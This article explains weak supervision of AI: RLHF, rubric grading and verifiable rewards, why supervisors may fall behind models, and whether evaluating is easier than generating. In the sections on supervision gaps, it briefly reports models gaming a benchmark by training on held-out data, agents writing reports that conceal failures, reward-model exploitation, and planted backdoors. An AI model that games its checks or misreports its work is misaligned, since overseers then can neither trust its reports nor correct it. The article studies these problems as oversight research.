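# Weak supervision of AI: training systems stronger than their supervisors, and the gap between generating and evaluating

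## Supervision in AI training: the basic terms

AI safety researchers now use "weak supervision" to mean training an AI system on the judgements of something less capable than the system. The supervisor may be a person, another model, a computer program or some combination. Researchers are interested in weak supervision because they expect that people will increasingly supervise systems more capable than they are, and hope that people can still do this because judging work is easier than doing it. Both ideas are based on how developers train language models today.

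That training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the training objective, since predicting the next word on a webpage is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. In post-training, developers try to correct this by giving the model answers to imitate, or by letting it produce its own answers and adjusting it according to how good they are.

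The training signal is what tells a model what counts as good output. It can be a text to copy or a single number. When it is a number, the usual method is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The algorithm does not check whether an answer deserved its score, so the result of training depends heavily on where the scores come from.

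### One task, four kinds of judge

In a small programming task, for example, a user might want a function that takes a list of calendar appointments, each with a start and end time, and merges the ones that overlap.

The most direct way to teach this is by demonstration. A programmer writes the function, and training makes the model more likely to produce that text, or something close to it, in response to such a request. The programmer's answer sets the standard for a good one, so the programmer must be able to do the task. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and began with a demonstration dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Demonstration doesn't work for tasks that nobody can perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body.

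Their way round this was to ask people for comparisons. In the appointments case, the model writes two versions of the function and a programmer picks the better one. She need not be able to write either of them. She does have to read them well enough to notice, say, that one works only if the list arrives sorted by start time. Since no one can do this for every answer in a training run, the researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. It gives each answer a score r, and a simple formula connects scores to choices:

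P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, a one-point lead for A means about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

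People therefore judge only the pairs they are shown, and the reward model scores everything else by extrapolating from those judgments. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, spent three to five seconds on each choice, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which there was no obvious way to write a reward by hand. The researchers assumed that a person picks at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. In the InstructGPT work, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

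A language model can also judge outputs from the start. For the appointments function, the grader receives the code and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria: does the function handle an empty list, does it merge appointments that share an endpoint, and could a colleague maintain it? The grader gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based training in roughly this way. People choose the criteria, but the grader must understand code well enough to apply them, for example by working out what the function would do with an empty list.

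An early and influential version of such model-written feedback came from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model produced two responses to a harmful request, and a model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a given principle. The reward model was trained on these choices instead of human ones, though people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF already relied partly on model feedback, since its reward comes from a model and not directly from a person.

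Finally, a program can return the reward. Developers write tests for the appointments function that pair each input list with the expected output list, run the code, and give full marks if every output matches and nothing otherwise. For a mathematics problem, the program can check the answer against an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method, which keeps the RLHF set-up but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verified as correct and zero otherwise. The program doesn't need to understand code, but whoever wrote the tests had to know the right output for each input and which inputs were worth testing. If no test includes one appointment that ends at 10:00 and another that starts at 10:00, the way the appointments function handles that case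 does not affect the reward.

Developers like automatic checks for practical reasons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, says that a program returns the same score every time using very little compute, and that developers can reason about what a known computation pushes the model towards. A learned reward model is an approximation, and the model being trained tends to learn to exploit its flaws. Models also learn to exploit flaws in tests. The guide recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to check this way.

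These sources can also depend on one another. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. During reinforcement learning, the judge answers yes or no and earns +1 if its answer agrees with the unit test results and −1 otherwise. The judge therefore learns to predict the results of tests that a person or program wrote earlier, and it may well overlook cases that those tests don't cover.

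### Generation, evaluation and verification

Generation is producing a candidate, such as an answer, a proof, a program or a design. Writing a demonstration is one example. Evaluation is judging how good a candidate is, by any means, as when someone chooses between two finished functions. Verification is evaluation by a procedure that settles whether a candidate meets a stated requirement, or specification.

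Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, uses smartphones as an illustration in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Designing a phone is generation. Comparing two phones to decide which is nicer to hold is evaluation. Counting a screen's pixels to check that there are as many as advertised is verification, because the count settles that question beyond dispute, although it doesn't show whether the phone is any good.

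Demonstrations require the supervisor to generate, comparisons and model grades require evaluation, and automatic checks verify. A passed test suite shows that the function gives the expected output on the tested inputs, but not that it merges every possible list correctly or that merging was what the user needed. With an answer key, somebody has to produce the answer before anyone can check against it. Other checks don't require this. For example, anyone can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third by multiplying them, even if nobody knew the factors beforehand.

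Authors in this field use "verifier" loosely. Both *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* and *SWE-Critix* apply the word to a language model that judges an answer. This is evaluation, because the model's judgment does not prove whether the answer is correct, even if such judgments are accurate nearly all the time.

### Two meanings of "weak supervision"

The phrase "weak supervision" was used in machine learning before anyone applied it to very capable AI, and there it refers to noisy labels that take little effort to produce. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presents a system meant to spare people from labelling training data by hand. To train a spam filter, for example, a user writes a handful of short rules, each right some of the time, instead of marking thousands of emails. The software combines the rules' outputs into a probable label for each email and trains a model on the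 result. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the labels are called "weak" because they are imperfect, but there are so many of them that quantity may make up for quality. In a user study of Snorkel, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster, and predictive performance was 45.5% higher on average than after seven hours of hand labelling. Those experts could have labelled any single example properly, but they were short of time.

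In the newer sense, weak supervision means that the supervisor is less capable than the model being trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) consider a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, when people cannot reliably tell whether the code is safe to run. To study this problem with existing systems, they replace the human supervisor with a small model, which labels examples that a much larger model then trains on.

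Burns and colleagues treat their problem as a special case of the older problem, since the labels are unreliable in both. They add that their kind of error is much harder to deal with. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a weak supervisor's errors depend on the example, so similar examples can be mislabeled in the same way. If every reviewer of the appointments function forgets about appointments that run past midnight, adding more of these reviews won't catch the bug.

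Weakness in this sense means being weak at doing a particular task. A weak supervisor can still judge some attempts at the task correctly. For example, someone with no idea how to control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip can usually tell from a short clip whether the robot did one.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that help a limited supervisor judge work it could not judge unaided. The definition has become more precise over the years, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two versions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to make effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. They pictured a robot that cleans offices. Its developers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours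 on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Oversight in this example is limited by time, since the user could tell a clean office from a dirty one if they had a few hours to inspect it.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) shifted the focus from supervisors' limited time to their limited competence. They consider how people can use labels, reward signals or critiques to supervise a system that may be better than they are at most of the skills a task requires. For example, they imagine people without medical training trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without ever being allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature. More time alone would not be enough, because the model holds much of the knowledge these people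 need and they have no straightforward way to be certain that it is right.

Researchers working on scalable oversight try to improve the supervision. Burns and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which is to leave the supervision poor and test whether a strong model can still learn to outperform its supervisor.

Whether laboratories already practise scalable oversight depends on how broadly the term is defined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. This claim is most plausible for elaborate protocols, such as a debate between two models in front of a judge. It is less plausible under a broad definition, because laboratories do train on model-written feedback, and Bai and colleagues presented their use of it as a way to scale supervision.

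### How the mix of signals has moved

In the InstructGPT work of 2022, people wrote the demonstrations and compared the model's outputs, and the reward model learned only from those comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a different arrangement. Simple rules or test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For harder-to-check tasks, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with a language model that grades answers against rubrics. The same model also produces the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

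People are even less directly involved in the last step, where the training signal comes entirely from other models. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for different domains, then merges more than ten of them into one by training a single student model to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on text the student wrote.

Rubric grades and automatic checks can also be combined. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubric grades for open-ended questions. In that work, the combination gave better results than either signal alone.

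AI developers still use human labels. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in 2026, Anthropic describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, but also says it uses crowd workers through outside platforms. Their work includes choosing between responses, much as the InstructGPT contractors did, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing.

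## Why supervisors are expected to become weaker than the systems they train

The crowd workers who compare Claude's responses can supervise it only as far as they can tell a better response from a worse one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues predicted that this would stop being enough. They argued that models more capable than people will behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate reliably, so that people will only be able to supervise them weakly. The reasoning can be set out in steps:

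1. AI systems will come to do the tasks that developers train them on better than human experts do.
2. Developers will still need a training signal for those tasks, and that signal will have to come from someone's or something's judgement of the work.
3. When a developer trains the most capable model so far, no more capable model exists to do the judging.
4. The judging therefore falls to people and models that are less capable at the task than the system they are training.

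Burns and colleagues wrote about human supervisors, and the third step extends their point to models. If the first three steps hold, the fourth follows, though a weaker supervisor may still recognise good work.

### Less skill, less time, less information

A supervisor can have less skill, time or information than the model, and any one of these gaps can exist without the other two.

Suppose a model writes a page of encryption code. A careful programmer who has never studied cryptography gets a month to check it and a complete record of how the model wrote it. She lacks only skill, but she may well miss a flaw that a cryptographer would spot in minutes. Now suppose a cryptographer receives a hundred such pages every morning. He could find the flaw in any one of them, but he doesn't have time to read them all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* expects the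 volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

A supervisor lacks information when it sees the result of the work but not how the system arrived at it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments. Every submission received a score, but some had earned it by breaking the rules, most often by training on data meant only for checking progress. The scores didn't show this, so Jaffe and Sherburn gave an auditing agent the transcripts and logs of each run and confirmed by hand whatever it flagged.

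Supervisors can't always tell from logs what an agent did or why. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes write reports that conceal failures.

Shortages of time, expertise and information need different remedies. Hiring more reviewers eases a shortage of time, but it doesn't help if the work involves cryptography and none of them understands it. Fuller logs provide more information, but they make a shortage of time worse because somebody has to read them.

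### Models that outperform experts

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they now outperform people at some of the work of building AI. The most direct comparison with experts is TasteVal, a set of eight research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so models cannot have seen the solutions.

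The test is meant to measure judgement about experiments separately from programming ability, so the model being tested describes an experiment in words, reads the result and decides what to try next. A second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used in AI data centres, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same budget and the same coding model, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The main measure compares how much computing the two sides needed to reach the same score:

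compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and the model took 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The slower trend arguably matters more for supervision, because an expert can probably recognise a result that she would have reached herself with more computing, but may struggle to judge one that she would never have reached.

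The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Neither the models nor the experts showed much originality, and none of their labelled submissions contained a major component that was new to the literature. TasteVal also does not test the ability to choose which problems are worth working on.

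Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports a test on more open-ended work. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour while investigating a problem with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

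This comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models have overtaken experts at designing experiments towards a fixed goal, but there is much weaker evidence that they are better at steering an open-ended investigation.

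### Training without a judge

Every TasteVal task comes with a program that scores submissions on data the researcher never sees. A developer could train a model on such tasks using these scores, without asking anyone whether an experiment was well designed. If most training can work this way, the supervisor's skill hardly matters and the argument fails at its second step.

This objection also weakens the evidence about experts. Models have most clearly overtaken people on tasks that can be scored automatically, where developers least need an expert's judgement. Weak supervision becomes a problem if that ability carries over to work that can't be scored this way.

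On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that their submissions would be scored but withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The lower figure also probably understates how the model would compare with the experts, because they had not worked under the same restrictions. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. An older model, Opus 4.5, built most of its tests from its training data, and they often predicted the real scores poorly.

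Outcomes can also arrive too late to train on. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which more intelligence cannot reveal any sooner. Whether an AI system would stay honest after people had given it real power is a similar question. To train for such things, developers need someone to judge the work before anyone knows the outcome.

A model can do this judging itself, as DeepSeek's V4 did when it graded answers during its own training. The supervisor is then as capable as the system in training, but a model that misunderstands a problem when answering it may well misunderstand it again when grading. People still choose the criteria and have to check whether the model applies them as intended, which will be hard if they cannot evaluate the answers themselves. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that the more developers rely on feedback from models,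 the less they can count on human feedback to correct mistakes.

### Help from nearly equal models

Only models at the frontier lack a stronger model to supervise them. A company that trails the leaders can train on a better model's judgements, and a leading company can use its largest model to supervise smaller ones. The best judge for the most capable model is usually its predecessor, which may be only slightly weaker.

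Some researchers hope to align stronger models by bootstrapping, a long-standing idea that Burns and colleagues describe. People align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a smarter one, and continue up the chain. No supervisor is much weaker than its student, but the people who start the chain fall further behind the newest models and depend on every model in between. If an early model learns something subtly wrong, its successors may learn it too.

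An older model can also narrow the gap with its successor by thinking for longer. In one variant of TasteVal, Opus 5.0 had to generate at least 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before it could wait idle for an experiment to finish. On six tasks, its multiplier was then statistically indistinguishable from that of the newer Opus 5.5, although its runs cost 42% more. The uncertainty was large, and the test measured how well the model designed experiments rather than how well it judged them. Still, the result suggests that developers could close part of the gap between generations by paying for more thinking from the weaker supervisor.

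A person with good AI tools may match a model that would beat her without them. TasteVal cannot show whether this is true, because its experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Anthropic compared its researchers with models at moments picked because the researchers had chosen well, and the researchers usually had the better next step. They were already working with Claude, so this is some evidence that a person and a model together can outdo the model alone, but the way the moments were picked makes it weak.

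The person also has to know when to reject the help. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people accepted automated suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong, and were more likely to agree with a system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

### Supervisors who lose skill

Mitchell and colleagues think that supervisors' own ability declines, partly because they oversee AI agents. The arguments above treat that ability as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on what she called the irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less its operators practise the task and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

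People become weaker supervisors of AI agents partly because they pay less attention. After approving many requests, users stop checking them closely. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people also lose the skills they need to check the work, and beginners may never acquire them.

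The evidence for this is uneven. Some of it is developers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue, and some comes from research on quite different activities, such as a study of brain connectivity in people writing essays. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites stronger support from Shen and Tamkin, who ran randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. But these developers were learning something new, and an established expert who starts supervising agents might lose her skills more slowly.

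Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to authorise and keep track of. This is a good reason to expect that adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

The decline could also affect training. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user who approves any fluent plan rewards the system for writing fluent plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations could interrupt this cycle by planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and making sure that people regularly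 do the underlying work without AI. They concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

### How far the shift has gone

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published about its own staff, found that by August 2026 the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Its share rose from 10% to 22%.

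The Korean summary also reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The waiting might also be a sign of close supervision, since the agent still needs a person's input before it continues. The reading figure is more worrying because it implies that much of the output goes unread.

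Reviewers across open-source AI projects now leave far fewer comments per line of code. Even so, agent-written code at Anthropic has so far been no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reverted later. This is a crude measure of harm, because code can survive for a long time with a flaw that nobody has noticed.

People have also handed over larger pieces of work to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

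Full autonomy is further off. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Supervisors at these companies already lack time, and often lack information about how the work was done. They have fallen behind in skill on some tasks but not on others.

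### When weak supervision would become normal

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will overtake people overall. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, predicts one of the earliest dates. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

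The forecasters' main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speedup due to AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

They then tried several ways of projecting the date. Extrapolating employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extrapolating the level of automation at Anthropic gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since several rely on data about a single company. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as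 high as 3. The forecasters also could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong, and their forecast, which moved a long way in three months, could move back.

TasteVal's trend points in the same direction. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes the skill they measured on small, easily scored tasks improves just as fast in frontier research.

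The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, but says it could if more computing and data don't produce good research judgement, or if chips and electricity run short. People would then stay ahead in the skills where they still lead, but they would not gain more time, because companies would keep deploying existing models. In the first weeks of one security programme, one such model, Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, more than defenders could quickly patch.

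On the AI Futures Project's dates, weak supervision would become normal in AI research within about a year, because the people training new models would be less skilled at research than the models they already had. On Erdil's median forecast, people could remain the more capable supervisors for some kinds of work until around 2040. But full automation requires AI to do all the work people do, whereas weak supervision of a task begins as soon as AI is better at it than the supervisor. Weak supervision could therefore become normal in some fields many years before 2040, even on Erdil's forecast. Opus 5.5 already seems to be better than the experts at designing experiments for small, well-scored problems.

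## When evaluating is easier than generating, and when it is not

Judging work can be easier than doing it in at least three senses. A computer may need fewer steps to check an answer than to find one. People may spend less time and money checking work than doing it. Someone who could not have done the work may still be able to tell whether it is good. Researchers tend to group all three under the phrase "verification is easier than generation", but one can be true of a task when another is false.

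An engineer might spend a week drawing a bracket for an aircraft wing. Checking the design by simulating the loads on it takes a computer trillions of steps, far more than the drawing software used. But checking takes less labour than drawing, because a technician can start the simulation in a few minutes. It also takes much less skill, since the technician only has to read off whether the part breaks.

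Checking a hospital's staff rota may take less computing than producing one, but it may not save human labour. A program can confirm in under a second that a rota breaks none of the ward's rules, while finding such a rota may take it hours. But if the rules exist only in the ward manager's head, writing them all down for the program could take her longer than drawing up the rota by hand.

Fact-checking an essay often takes less skill than writing it but more labour. A historian might write one from memory in an afternoon. A student who couldn't write one as good could still check every date and quotation, though it might take him a week in the library.

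A computer may be able to check work that even an expert cannot read unaided. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, although she had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

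Weak supervision depends most on the skill claim. When supervisors are short of time, it also depends on the labour claim. The computing claim is less directly relevant, but it is the only one with an exact mathematical form.

### Certificates and the class NP

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) introduces the mathematics with the example of an employee at Meta whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed list takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair of users. Finding such a list is much harder, because nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group, and even a network of a million users contains about 10^1185 groups of 300.

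The list of names is a certificate, which is information that lets a checker confirm that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A question belongs to the class NP if a program can check its certificates in polynomial time, and a case has a certificate that passes exactly when its answer is yes. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A question belongs to the class P if a program can answer it in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself.

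Whether everything in NP is also in P is an open question. Aaronson (2017) recounts in *P ?= NP* that John Nash came close to posing it in a 1955 letter about cryptography to the US National Security Agency. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, there are problems for which checking a solution is fast but no method of finding one is fast on every input, although many inputs may still be easy.

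In November 2026 Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart of this conjecture. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result using two formulas for an n-by-n grid of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products, some with a plus sign and some with a minus, and the permanent is the same sum with every sign a plus. The determinant can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but Anthropic proved that the permanent cannot. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had seen this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving that P and NP differ. Anthropic's proof does not settle whether they do, so the general form of the computing claim remains a conjecture.

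Factoring shows how large the difference can be in practice. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number made by multiplying two primes, published as a challenge to find them. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, equivalent to about 1,100 processors running for the whole ten days.

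Checking the result takes one multiplication. Each factor has 135 digits, so long multiplication needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. The check does not depend on how Weis found the factors.

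How hard the search is depends on the methods people know, so it can get easier. Weis factored RSA-896 16 days after another challenge number, RSA-260, was factored (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Ordinary computers still cannot factor 2048-bit numbers, but nobody has proved that factoring has no fast method.

Many other problems have certificates. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of a differential equation. Anyone can substitute a proposed solution into the equation and see whether it works, however its author found it. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate that no better solution exists, so a phone can check a solution found by a powerful computer.

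Proving that something does not exist is usually harder than proving that it does. A list of names is enough to prove that a network contains 300 people who are all friends with one another, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, for networks in general, that no such group exists. Supervisors often need this second kind of proof, such as when they must establish that a program has no security flaw. A reviewer can usually confirm a reported flaw by triggering it, but if nobody has found one, she has to judge whether anyone has looked hard enough.

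### When checking saves nothing

Checking the sum of two 1,000-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again. The same is true of many mathematics problems whose answer is a single number. *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that without an answer key, checking a solution to a competition problem is almost as hard as producing it, because the final number doesn't show the reasoning. A written derivation makes the check easier by saving the checker work, although in principle she could work out everything in it from the problem and the answer.

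In other cases, checking is harder than generating. It is easier to write one's own signature than to decide whether a signature is genuine. Anyone can run a photograph of a dog through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of apparently random data, but it is very hard to tell from the string that the photograph showed a dog. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone given only the product may have to factor it to find out whether it has exactly two prime factors.

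Whoever produced the hash or the product knows something the evaluator does not. If they hand over the photograph or the two primes, the evaluator can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Whether evaluation is easy therefore depends partly on what is submitted, and a supervisor can sometimes make a hard judgement easy by requiring more information along with the work.

### Leike's case

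In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gives the signature and the dog picture as exceptions to the principle that evaluating is easier than generating, which he says holds across many domains. His evidence comes from formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research, but not all of it supports the same claim.

The formal problems are mostly in NP, so they are relevant to the computing claim. Games support the skill claim, because a sport is only worth watching if most of the audience can tell who is winning, and only interesting as a contest if very few of them could play as well. His smartphone example also supports it. Employment is mainly relevant to the labour claim. A company couldn't realistically put as much effort into assessing its employees' work as they put into doing it, yet if assessment with less effort didn't work at all, promotions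 and firings would be essentially random.

Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Different committees judging the same papers still agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and two committees can agree and both be wrong. Since the reviewers are researchers in the same field as the writers, the example supports the claim that evaluating takes less labour than generating much more than the claim that it takes less skill.

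The list is probably not a fair sample either. Audiences give up on sports they can't follow, and companies prefer to hire outsiders for work they can assess, so most familiar examples are ones where evaluation is easy. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements as a market where it isn't. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to test the supplements, and many products don't contain the amount of active ingredient stated on the label.

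He adds two caveats that matter more for AI. One is that work may be much harder to evaluate if its author is trying to deceive the evaluator. For example, someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would approve the training code.

The other caveat is that evaluation can depend on feedback from the real world. Code is easy to evaluate largely because people can run it. If the code might break out of its test environment, a reviewer has to read it before running it, and Leike concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He also accepts that his examples do not establish that evaluation is easier than generation in alignment research, though he thinks they are strong evidence for it.

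### Wentworth's counterexample

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that evaluating is easier than generating. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is trivial to write one, for example a program that prints a single word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

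To prove this, suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a program will halt. Someone could then write a program D that runs H to check whether D will halt and does the opposite, running forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

It can be extremely hard to tell whether a particular program will halt, even though an answer exists. For example, a programmer can write a short program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and stops if it finds one. For more than 150 years after the conjecture was posed, nobody knew whether this program would ever halt.

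The difficulty is that a checker has to handle any program it is given, including ones designed to mislead, while an author can stick to simple programs that she understands. *Rethinking Verifiability* makes a related point about program length. Adding a few lines to any checker can turn it into a generator that tries candidates until one passes, although it may take impractically long to run. There is no general way to turn a generator into a checker, because the generator may produce only some of the correct answers, so an answer it doesn't produce could still be correct.

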